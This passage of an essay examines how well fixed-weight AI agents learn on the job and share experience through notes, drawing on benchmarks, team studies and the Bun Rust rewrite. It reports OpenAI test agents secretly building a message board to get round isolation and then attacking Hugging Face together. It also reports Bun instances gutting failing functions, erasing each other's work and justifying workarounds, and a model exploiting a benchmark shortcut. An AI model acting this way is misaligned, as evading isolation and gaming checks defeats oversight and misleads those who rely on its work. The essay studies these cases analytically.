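Asawa and colleagues found that systems commonly stuck to a wrong belief they had formed early, even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Some systems instead changed their beliefs too readily. In one sales forecasting run, an agent decided that it had forecast too many king-size bed frames for New York and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. When its score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that it had forecast too few and raised its prediction for 2039 from 228 to 499. The drop was tiny and the score covered 75 separate forecasts,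 but the agent let it override everything it had previously seen of that store.

A third agent, working on the survival task, had useful evidence and did not use it. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients from a study that lacked the variables defining 28 of them. Earlier studies had recorded those variables. The agent decided that the definitions came from some other study and did not apply, so it submitted the same three numbers for all 28 groups. Its reward was 0.005, about what it would have earned by reporting the study's overall average for every group.

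If the bed-frame agent had written its conclusions to a shared folder, other copies would have read one year that New York demand was flat and the next year that it was growing 16% annually.

### Models released since the summer

Continual Learning Bench tested models that were current in the spring of 2026. In late November its leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems, but two other benchmarks include results for newer ones.

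*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, has 120 tasks that more than fifty professionals wrote from their own work. Each task has five levels. An agent has to pass one level to reach the next, and later levels draw on the findings and files of earlier ones. In one task, a chip company uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first works out which later bug fixes affect the company's chips. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, prepares a security review, and writes a notice to customers about chips the company has already sold. To pass, a submission must meet every requirement on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. The agents' weights stay fixed, but they keep their notes and skills from one task to the next.

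In one run, agents that failed a level learned which category of requirement they had missed and could try once more. The best of 17 configurations, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the levels in that run and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. With a single attempt and no feedback, it passed 42.17%. Sixteen of the 17 configurations did better with feedback and a second attempt, and the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points.

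The 5.3 points combine the effect of the feedback with that of a second chance, which helps even an agent that learns nothing, so they don't measure the value of learning alone. The exam's designers say that isolating what agents retain between tasks would require a separate comparison in which memory is reset before each task and everything else stays the same. Without it, the exam measures how well agents do connected work, but gives little evidence of how much of their success comes from experience.

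The pass rates level by level don't settle the question either. In the run with feedback, Opus 5 passed 103 first levels, 68 second, 47 third, 40 fourth and 28 fifth. After passing one level, it passed the next between 66% and 85% of the time, with no decline towards the end, although the checklists get longer. What it learned on the early levels may have offset the growing difficulty. But the tasks in which it reached level four may just have been the ones it was good at from the start.

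Scores on the exam also depended heavily on the harness, the software that assembles a model's context, runs its commands and stores its notes. Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With feedback, they passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent, about two-thirds more than the 16.8% they passed in OpenClaw. Differences in how the harnesses store and retrieve experience may account for some of this gap, but the harnesses differ in other ways too.

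Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has measured how much successive generations of models learn from practice, so its results show a change over time. Its benchmark, EBR-bench, uses Earthborne Rangers, a board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The player builds a deck of cards, explores a wilderness and pursues up to 21 objectives in the part of the game Epoch uses. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agents play repeatedly, may keep notes, and know that only their last playthroughs count.

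Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that, at launch in July, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over runs of 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives that an expert reached. The player loses cards when the character tires, and a day in the game ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way, and a player who moves at random loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and did not get better at avoiding these losses.

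The agents also explored too little. A strong deck may allow twice the score of a weak one, and the agents could use most of the playthroughs to experiment, but they kept choosing similar decks. Opus 4.8 tried about a quarter as many kinds of deck as some older models. When Epoch gave the agents a strategy guide by an experienced player, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives (a more detailed guide later had a larger effect). At that stage the models struggled both to discover good strategies and to carry out the ones they were given.

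Later that month, Epoch began to isolate learning in much the same way as Asawa and colleagues. An agent plays either ten times or twice, and its result is the better of its last two playthroughs. Its learning score is the ten-playthrough result minus the two-playthrough result. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the scores were zero or negative at the time of an outside audit in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three. Epoch attributes the change to better notes.

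This is the best evidence that the third step of the argument, that deployed models keep little of what they learn, is becoming less true. The agents' weights did not change during play, and their contexts were too small to hold ten playthroughs, so the improvement must have come through summaries and notes. Epoch also tried runs of 18 playthroughs but gave them up because the extra practice added little. The auditors, a company called Generality Labs, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes when long-term strategy would have been more useful. They proposed making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it wants to know whether models will do that unprompted, so its scores probably understate what models could learn with more help.

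GPT-6 Astra did better still by finding a shortcut. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page on one of the benchmark's makers, reports that Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single card. Earlier models had used the card but hadn't found the trick. The best of the human players Epoch recruited had found it too. Epoch banned the card because it lets a player skip most of the strategy the benchmark is supposed to measure. A discovery like this is as easy to write down and share as the furniture firm's table layout.

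Astra also learns quickly inside a single session. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that an agent has to work out by acting in them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. This is stronger support for Patel's claim that models become useful partway through a session than his own experience with essays. Learning more in a session also makes forgetting a bigger problem, because a copy has more to lose when the session ends.

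### Forty copies against one

All three of these longer tests mainly follow a single learner through a sequence of problems, so none directly measures how much many copies learn from one another. But the reset condition in Continual Learning Bench can stand in for a group of copies that cannot communicate. Suppose a firm gives 40 copies one database question each. Each copy starts with no experience of the database, as the system does after a reset. With Claude Code, the 40 copies would earn about 8.2 of 40 possible points, while one copy that answers all 40 questions in order and remembers what it finds earns 22.1.

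On this task, the 40 copies together do about 37% as well as one copy working alone. They finish much sooner, but the reward counts only correct answers and saved queries, not elapsed time. If the firm cares mainly about speed, or if queries are cheap, it should still use the 40 copies. On poker, by contrast, 120 separate copies of Sonnet 4.6 would win nearly as much as one copy that remembers every hand.

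Keeping the whole history in the context worked best for one copy over a few dozen problems, but it can't work for a large group for long. The longest task has only 120 problems, and most tasks are far shorter than a job that lasts months. A thousand copies produce far more in a day than one context can hold, so a group has to select and compress its experience. The dedicated memory systems do this, with the mixed results shown in the table.

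Neither Continual Learning Bench nor Continual Learning Exam tested a system that changes its weights while it works. Continual Learning Bench allows such systems, and Asawa and colleagues hope others will submit them. Until somebody does, the 25.4% measures how well substitutes for continual learning perform, and nobody can say from these results how much better online training would do on the same problems.

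Epoch has made a limited attempt to test groups. Because models kept retrying the same strategies, it added a version of EBR-bench in which a head agent can direct and exchange messages with up to four others, each playing its own game at the same time. Its leaderboard still ranks models by how well they play alone.

The database task would allow a more direct measurement. Forty copies could answer the questions in four rounds of ten, writing what they found to a shared store after each round. If they scored close to 8.2, sharing would have barely helped, and if they scored close to 22.1, they would have learned about as much as the single copy in a tenth of the time.

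## What large groups of models with fixed weights have achieved together

A test of forty copies with a shared store would be small compared with the groups of models that did real work with fixed weights in 2026. Some of what those groups achieved counts against the idea that forgetting severely limits what copies can do.

### The agents' message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran experiments to test how well its models could attack computer systems. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reports that the experiments used tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate anyway by turning a storage area for software packages into an unapproved message board. They posted more than 70,000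 messages and files there in less than a week.

The agents mainly shared what they had learned about getting into systems. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan et al., 2026), which proposes a way to share experience between agents by design, says that findings spread from one run to another and gave the agents capabilities that none of them could have reached alone. About 700 of the agents later attacked the AI company Hugging Face together. OpenAI supplied the tasks and the computers, but nobody set up the channel the agents used to share findings or told them to cooperate.

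This is probably the best evidence against a tight limit, because the agents built their own substitute for shared learning while their weights stayed the same. They created a store that all of them could read, which is s in the update rule. But nobody set out to compare them with similar agents that had no board, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The 1,200 also may not all have been copies of one model. And a method of attack is unusually easy to share, since it fits in a file and any agent that reads it can run it to see whether it works. Patel's editors would struggle to put their sense of what an audience likes into a post, and readers couldn't quickly check it.

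### Sixty-four copies and one engineer

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used up to 64 instances of a Claude model at a time to translate Bun, a popular program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Programmers have to manage memory themselves in Zig, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust catches many such mistakes before a program runs. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig. He ran about 50 workflows, which are scripts that start many instances and pass work from one to the next. The job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

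The instances shared what they knew through files:

- a porting guide, which Claude wrote after Sumner had spent three hours discussing with it how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust;
- a table, which other instances compiled, of how long each part of each data structure has to stay in memory;
- the code itself, in a repository where all the instances saved their work;
- lists of errors. When the finished translation would not compile (that is, turn into a program the computer can run), the roughly 16,000 error messages became a queue of work for the 64 instances.

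Most of the lessons from the job itself reached the instances through Sumner. Two minutes into the main run, instances that shared a folder started using commands that set aside or erased one another's unsaved work. He had Claude rewrite the workflow's instructions to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some instances replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones, and others wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. He told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem was gone within hours. Every instance that started afterwards benefited from each correction, which is pooling in the full sense, but it relied on a person to notice what had gone wrong and decide what the others needed to know.

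Sumner and his team also supplied a way to check whether the new version behaved correctly. Bun's existing tests make over a million checks, and because they are not written in Zig, they worked on the new version unchanged. The tests contain much of what people had learned about how Bun should behave, and any copy could use them without understanding where that knowledge came from.

The new version passed all the tests on six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged it on 14 May. It introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has fixed, and the next release fixes 128 older ones. Sumner works for Anthropic and used an unreleased Anthropic model, so he has reasons to make the project look good. At least one of his claims has independent support. Willison (2026), a programmer, examined his own installation of Anthropic's Claude Code and found convincing evidence that it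 ships with the Rust version.

The model already knew Zig and Rust from training, so further practice would have helped it little. It lacked knowledge of Bun, but the guide, the table and the old code supplied enough. The project shows that copies can do work that would take a small team a year when the job is a translation with an automatic check. Having the same copies decide what Bun should do next year would be a better test of the effects of forgetting.

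### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

The largest group is at Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic rates its AI research and development on a scale that Epoch AI devised, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It says Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI leads or collaborates closely in more than 90% of the work. None of the work Anthropic measured is fully autonomous, so people still supply the goals and supervision.

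Anthropic's figures cover how many agents there are and how much they do, but not what they pass on to one another. One thing agents pass on is code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its products, so each new agent starts from code that earlier agents wrote. That code preserves the results of their work, but not the approaches they tried and gave up, unless somebody writes those down.

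How much this has sped up research is disputed. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, doesn't think this means eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. Benzinga reports that Anthropic's August risk report describes research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The two estimates may measure slightly different things, since a company's research also depends on how many experiments its chips can run.

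On either estimate, research has grown far less than code. The growth is also small for 30,000 agents, if an agent can do anything like the work of a person. Forgetting could be part of the explanation, but there are several other possible explanations, and controlled experiments are a better way to look for them.

### Teams of agents under test

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave the single agent and the team the same total budget. They organised the teams in four ways. Independent agents worked alone, and a program simply joined their outputs. Centralised teams had a lead agent that handed out parts of the task and checked the results. In decentralised teams the agents debated as equals,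 and hybrid teams had a lead agent and some direct discussion between agents.

The table shows a single agent's success rate, averaged over the models, and how much higher or lower that rate was for two kinds of team. The changes are relative, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as 81%.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Independent agents | Agents with a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
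| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally into separate parts. One agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the leader combines what they find. Making an object in Minecraft takes a series of steps, each of which depends on the last. A single agent that has to make a stone wall looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in a grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were barely necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages. Decentralised teams did best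 on web research, where they scored 9% above a single agent, but in Minecraft they scored 42% below one. Overall, teams averaged 0.3% worse than single agents.

The teams lost because the overhead of dividing the work outweighed the benefit. Forgetting between sessions played no part, since each task is separate. But teams do lose information in a related way within a session, because they have to compress what each member knows into messages, whereas a single agent has everything it has seen in one context.

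Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents usually stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule was right for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark on which they tested it. However, it is less certain than they suggest, because the statistical effect behind it is no longer significant once they account for similarities between results from the same benchmark.

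They also estimate a limit on team size. The number of turns a team needs grows faster than the number of agents, and by their formula ten agents would take about 157 turns, while a single agent takes seven. They say that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once there are more than three or four. But in their tests with up to nine agents, one of the two models they tried kept improving up to seven agents.

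The ceiling depends on the token budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. The instances that rewrote Bun produced 690 million tokens of output, more than 140,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues' results are therefore useful for deciding how to use a small amount of computing power, but people who expect a lot from copying expect to use vastly more. The results by type of task probably carry over to larger budgets better than the ceiling does, because a Minecraft agent with a bigger budget could think for longer but would still have to wait for the previous step.

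### Copies that make the same mistakes

A firm might run a thousand copies to get a better judgment, by asking all of them the same question and averaging the answers. How much this helps depends on how far their errors are related. Suppose that each copy's error has the same typical size, and that any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Averaging N such judgments is as good as averaging

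$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, a thousand copies count as 5.0, and ten copies already count as 3.6. However many copies the firm adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is five.

Suppose the furniture firm asks for a forecast of next year's bed frame sales, and a single copy is typically wrong by 100 frames. If the copies' errors were independent, the average of a thousand forecasts would be wrong by about 3. If the errors had a correlation of 0.2, the average would be wrong by about 45. The average of just ten forecasts with that correlation would be wrong by about 53, so the other 990 copies would add little.

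The formula applies to judgments, so it didn't limit how much code the 64 instances that rewrote Bun could write, since each worked on something different. It does apply to how they checked one another. Two instances reviewed every change and were told to look for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers had the same weights as the instance that wrote the code but saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner found that this worked. One reviewer noticed that the program would free a piece of memory while another part of it was still using that memory.

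Most of the 19 bugs that got through came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" always runs the code inside it, while Rust's "debug_assert!" leaves that code out of the released version. An instance that overlooks the difference when writing code may well overlook it when reviewing code, and a second reviewer with the same weights adds much less than the first. The bugs don't prove this, since the tests and the human engineers missed them too.

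Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring how alike agents are. They compared the text that agents on the same team produced. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity was between 0.41 and 0.50, depending on how they organised the team. Teams with a similarity above 0.5 succeeded slightly less often. But two agents can write similar text and make different mistakes, or write different text and make similar mistakes, so these figures can't be used as values of ρ, and the correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration.

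Mixing different models to reduce correlation helped little in a small web research trial by Kim and colleagues. Centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up entirely of the strong model, so any gain from independence was smaller than the loss from using weaker models. Decentralised mixtures did 2 points better, mostly because of their stronger members.

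A cheaper way is to give identical copies different starting points. The website Live in the Future describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine agents worked for five days, about 800 hours in total, on how to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. Each received a vague prompt pointing it in a different direction. According to the website, they nearly solved a problem on which most earlier methods had recovered only about a fifth of the strong model's potential. I would be careful with this account because it is second-hand and concerns two small models.

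 The account does suggest that a person can make copies differ by what they put in the context, with no change to the weights.

### Steps that cannot run side by side

Extra copies only speed up the part of a job that people can divide. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the limit. If a fraction f of the work has to happen in sequence, N copies finish the job faster than one by a factor of

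$$S = \frac{1}{f + \frac{1-f}{N}}$$

If 5% of the work is sequential, 64 copies are about 15 times as fast as one, a thousand are 19.6 times as fast, and adding more copies can never make the work go more than 20 times as fast.

The Bun project slowed down in roughly this way. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went on getting the program to run and pass its tests. In the busiest hour, on 6 May, the instances saved 695 changes to the repository. On 13 May, the day before Sumner merged the new version, they never saved more than 14 in an hour. By then fewer problems remained, and each fix had to wait for a full round of tests on every platform.

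Disk space and speed also limited the instances. After they had erased one another's work, Sumner could not give each one its own copy of the repository because the disk would have filled up. He could only split the 64 instances among four copies, so 16 still had to share each folder. At times a single slow search froze the disk for minutes.

Some delays have nothing to do with computers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's example that no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed. The article also describes a future in which people still set the direction of research and a company of 100 does the work of 100,000, so each person would have to direct the equivalent of a thousand workers.

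Human review limits how much copies can achieve together. If a person needs one hour to check work that would have taken them ten hours to do, copies can multiply that person's output by ten at most. Sumner got round this limit by not reading all of the million lines of new code. He compared a lot of it with the old code, but for most of it he relied on the tests and on evidence that the reviewing instances were catching errors. Anthropic does something similar when it monitors its agents for dangerous behaviour. According to Mint, automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious cases. Having copies do the review removes the wait for human reviewers, but it makes the correlation between the copies' errors matter more.

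### Which limits continual learning would loosen

Continual learning would not shorten a drug study that takes decades, and it would do little to make tests run faster. It could still shorten sequential work, because a copy that has fixed similar faults before should need fewer attempts, and so fewer rounds of testing.

It would do more about correlated errors, if the firm let its copies grow apart. Suppose that a thousand copies work in ten groups of a hundred, and that each group spends months on a different part of the business and keeps what it learns. Say the correlation stays at 0.2 within a group but falls to 0.05 between groups. The effective number of judgments is then

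$$\frac{1000}{1 + 99 \times 0.2 + 900 \times 0.05} \approx 15$$

which is three times as many as before. If the firm instead trained everything the copies had learned into one set of weights, they would be alike again, and the effective number might go back to five. Each copy would know more, however. To match the average of the ten specialised groups, the shared training would have to cut each copy's own error by about 43%. Either could be the better choice, depending on whether the firm's problem is that its copies know too little or that they are all wrong together.

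Giving copies different contexts already achieves some of this separation, as it did for the Bun reviewers. But months of varied experience won't fit in a context, so continual learning should let copies differ more deeply than prompts allow.

Copies that learn should also need fewer tokens to coordinate. The instances that rewrote Bun read about 78 billion tokens and wrote 690 million, or roughly 113 read for each one written. Much of that reading is unavoidable, because an agent rereads its context at every step. But some of it was the guide, the table and the old code, which a copy that had worked on Bun for a year would partly know already. However, learning would sometimes make the team unnecessary, if Kim and colleagues are right that teams help least where a single agent already does well.

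Continual learning could either reduce or increase the need for human review. People check a trusted colleague's work less closely than a stranger's, and a copy that remembered earlier corrections would need fewer of them. But Anthropic's agents need much less checking if many of them run on the same weights, because one evaluation of the model covers every instance. *Learning on the Job* gives the need for a fresh evaluation after every update as one reason to keep weights fixed. If 30,000 agents each had weights that changed with their own experience, the company would have to evaluate 30,000 different systems, and do so again whenever they learned something.

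## Passing experience between copies through written notes

A company can avoid evaluating thousands of slightly different models if it keeps the weights fixed and lets the copies write what they learn into a shared store. OpenAI's agents did this without permission when they built their message board. Notes are the easiest substitute for continual learning, so whether forgetting holds back a large group of copies depends heavily on how much of their experience they can pass on in writing.

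### How a lesson reaches another copy

*Learning on the Job*, by Valentin Tablan and two colleagues at The Memory Company, tests the company's own product, Spark. Spark is a shared store that passes lessons from one instance to another.

1. The first instance finishes its job and learns whether the result was right.
2. It looks back over the session and writes a rule that pairs a situation with an action. At the furniture firm this could be "when adding up sales from the older table, leave out rows with negative prices". It also writes the question that a later instance would probably ask.
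3. Software rejects notes that look malicious or worthless, and folds duplicates into existing notes.
4. A later instance, with the same weights and an empty context, sends the store a question. The software returns the most relevant notes, with a preference for those that earlier readers rated as correct and useful.
5. The instance reads the notes, does its job and rates them in turn.

Every copy has to read the note again in every new session.

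Memory systems differ mainly in what they write down. The table shows what six kinds of system might record after the furniture firm's instance has worked out the layout of the two tables. The descriptions of Mem0 and ACE are based on Philip and colleagues.

| Kind of memory | How it works | What it might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | Keeps everything the instance read and did | Every failed query and absurd total, in order |
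| Compacted summary | The model condenses a full context into a shorter account | "Sales totals now correct after fixing the queries" |
| Notepad | The model keeps its own notes and rewrites them as it likes | A page on the two tables, with some guesses |
| Retrieved facts (Mem0) | Software extracts single facts, and revises or deletes old ones | "In the older table, region means warehouse code" |
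| Playbook (ACE) | A list of lessons with scores, which the model edits in small steps | "Look at a column's values before using it" |
| Skill file | Instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with code | A tested query that combines the tables correctly |

The summary in the table is missing the only part that another copy needs. In 2025, Patel ran into this problem with Claude Code, which would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard to find together because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts in a context and silently dropped rules about how the model should behave.

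Commercial uses of written notes include the summaries in Claude Code, the fact databases behind chat assistants, and systems like Spark, which lets agents with different users and different underlying models read the same notes. Most of the research systems that Tablan and colleagues reviewed return notes only to the agent that wrote them, so other agents don't learn from them.

### Reading someone else's notes

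Tablan and colleagues tested Spark on 97 customer-service jobs at a simulated bank. Another model plays the customer, and the agent succeeds if the bank's database ends up exactly right. The agent can search about 700 policy documents with or without notes, so the notes help only if they add something the documents don't make obvious. Each agent went through all 97 jobs four times, starting with an empty store.

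Mistral Large, an open-weight model, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes. Its success rate rose to 10.3% when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with these corrections.

Almost all of the improvement came from repeating the same jobs. In the first round, Sonnet solved 26 jobs with a store and 22 without, and Mistral solved 9 with corrections and 6 without. The gains were this small even though, by the end of that round, the store held lessons from nearly all the other jobs. By the fourth round, Sonnet was solving 48. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each job depends on its own decisive rule. The store therefore worked like a file of past cases. That is useful to a bank that gets the same kinds of request every day, but it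 is narrower than an employee's learning, since experience with one kind of request helped little with another.

The researchers then froze each model's store of notes and gave it to the other model. With Sonnet's notes, Mistral succeeded in 28.9% of attempts, up from 17.0% while writing its own. Sonnet's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's notes, even though Mistral is a much weaker model. But good notes did not guarantee success. On the 49 jobs that Mistral had never solved without notes and that Sonnet had solved at least once while building its store, Mistral succeeded in only 31% of attempts with Sonnet's notes.

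I would treat these as a vendor's figures. Each condition ran once, and the feedback was always correct, which no bank can count on. The corrections also contained the right answer, so the test measures how well a store passes on solutions that someone else supplied. Learning only whether an attempt succeeded or failed helped much less.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, looked for lessons that carry over from one kind of task to another. They ran a coding agent on six programming benchmarks and gave it, for each task, the three most relevant notes from the other benchmarks. GPT-5-mini solved an average of 52.3% of tasks without notes, 53.4% with full logs of earlier commands, 53.8% with extracted workflows, 54.6% with summaries, and 56.0% with short general insights. More abstract notes helped more, because details from an unrelated task can mislead. One agent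 ran into errors when it followed commands from an old log that did not suit its own task.

The gain of 3.7 percentage points is small and less reliable than it looks. On one of the benchmarks, scores move in steps of a twelfth, so its 8-point gain is probably one extra task. The notes mostly passed on good working habits, such as finding out how the work will be judged and writing a quick test, which a better-trained model might already have. Specific algorithms accounted for 5.5% of the gains. Performance rose as Kim, Kang and colleagues enlarged the pool of notes, which is more encouraging for large groups.

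They also swapped notes between models. In single attempts on three of the benchmarks, GPT-5-mini solved 54.3% of tasks with its own notes, 52.8% and 51.8% with notes from two other models, and 51.5% with no notes. Notes from another copy of the same model should therefore be at least as useful as notes from a different model. In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026), notes written by a MiniMax model reduced the errors that Claude left in a set of speech transcripts from 6.68% to 6.08% of words. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) concludes that moving notes to a different dataset does more damage than moving them to a different model. For a group of identical copies, the harder problem is therefore that they work on different kinds of tasks.

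### The saxophone argument

Patel's objection to notes concerns skill more than facts. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel asks us to imagine instead that each student gets one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. The notes get longer, but no student learns to play. Patel thinks users of language models are stuck with this method because they can teach a model only through written instructions.

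The comparison is partly unfair to the copies, because each new child starts with untrained lips and fingers, whereas a new copy lacks only the previous copy's experience from one session. The notes therefore only have to record what that session added. They would still fail if the session added adjustments too fine or too numerous to write down, as may happen when a copy learns to control a robot.

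Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, had GPT-6 Astra operate a simulated two-armed robot. Astra saw camera pictures and the robot's own position readings, and chose where the grippers should go next. It practised each of 26 tasks, such as inserting a peg, on up to 15 training scenes. After every attempt it rewrote one file of notes of at most 32 kilobytes. Yao and colleagues then froze the file and tested Astra on 510 scenes.

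Astra succeeded in 46.7% of the test scenes without the notes and 81.7% with them. On tasks that need high precision, it went from 11.3% to 82.5%, while the best network trained specifically for robot control reached 36.3%. Astra had an outline of the steps from one demonstration both with and without the notes, so the difference came from the notes on its own practice. It was not replaying old movements, since in a typical test only 11% of the positions it moved to were within a centimetre of any position in its notes.

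This is strong evidence against the saxophone argument as a general claim. Every test began with a new copy of Astra that had read the notes but never practiced the task, and four out of five copies did well. However, the simulator paused while Astra thought, whereas a saxophonist has to play in real time. The notes also didn't help with every task. In a smaller trial with ten scenes for each task, they raised the number of successes at peg insertion from one to nine, but successes at a task with a nut stayed at one.

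Two further results partly support Patel. Yao and colleagues tested notes on four high-precision tasks. When Astra moved the arms itself, notes raised the success rate from 15.0% to 47.5%. When Astra chose what to do and a separate network, π0.5, moved the arms, notes raised it only from 22.5% to 25.0%. Notes could improve Astra's instructions to π0.5, but improving how π0.5 carried them out would have required training.

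The other result is that notes can leave out habits their readers need. When Yao and colleagues gave Astra's notes to weaker models, the success rate rose from 23.8% to 53.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only from 0.8% to 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When lifting an object, DeepSeek often set the gripper to the object's measured width, so it touched the object without squeezing it. Astra nearly always closes the gripper fully, so its notes never mention the need to do so.

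Copies of Astra don't need to tell each other about habits that come from their shared weights. A note should therefore convey more between copies of one model than between two people, who can't assume the same background. But a habit that one copy picks up during a session isn't in those weights, and the copy can pass it on only if it notices the habit.

### Skills that fit in text, code or tools

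These experiments suggest that a note can pass on a skill when the reader can already do everything the note requires. Facts, such as the meaning of a column, easily meet this condition. So do procedures, including the checks and recovery steps that made the difference for Astra. Models may even write such notes better than people do. In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition*, the word error rate was 7.17% with notes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7.43% with notes by a human expert.

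Code can hold some skills that prose can't, because the reader only has to run it. A copy can use the furniture firm's tested query without knowing why it leaves out negative prices. A feel for which customers will pay late is partly a prediction from past payments, and a statistical model can make that prediction even though the feel itself seems hard to write down. Philip and colleagues include such models among their memory systems. On the sales forecasts in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 earned almost the same reward with a system that could fit a statistical model to past results as it did with the full history, at about a third of the cost. Every copy at the furniture firm could use the same fitted model of late payments, and the firm could update it whenever a customer paid.

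Patel's editors are a harder case, because none of the small observations behind their skill is worth a note by itself. A firm could save every passage he has rewritten and show a selection to each new copy. It is an open question whether a copy shown a few hundred examples would edit as well as someone with years of practice, and taste has no quick pass-or-fail test like checking whether a peg went in. I expect changes to the weights to have their clearest advantage in skills like this, which consist of thousands of small preferences, and in fast physical control.

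### Good lessons in the wrong place

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* that a correct lesson can do more harm than good. The learning curve for a thousand copies assumed that another copy's lesson might help little but would never do harm. Their agent repaired short programs from nine families of bugs over 12 rounds. After each round, a model proposed a new instruction of up to 360 characters, and the system accepted it only if it passed tests on fresh programs.

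In each of eight runs, the system accepted a single instruction, which came from errors in handling boundary cases, such as the first or last item in a list. On a scale from 0 to 1, the instruction raised the score on boundary errors by 0.40 and lowered the score on four other error families by 0.12 to 0.46. Agents that followed it on every task averaged 0.713, below the 0.775 of agents that never learned anything. Agents that followed it only on boundary errors averaged 0.816.

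A longer experiment with 27 runs makes it possible to estimate how reliable retrieval has to be. At the end, agents scored 0.862 with the right instruction for each task, 0.764 with only the initial instruction, and 0.686 when Cheng and colleagues deliberately gave them a wrong one. If an agent gets the right instruction with probability p and a wrong one otherwise, notes help when

$$0.862\,p + 0.686\,(1-p) > 0.764$$

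which means that p has to be above about 0.44. An agent that picks the right lesson less often would do better without any. Picking well gets harder as the store grows, and Kim, Kang and colleagues found that fairly elaborate ways of choosing did worse than simple similarity of meaning. They also describe notes that look relevant and lead an agent astray, and notes about testing that make it too confident in superficial checks.

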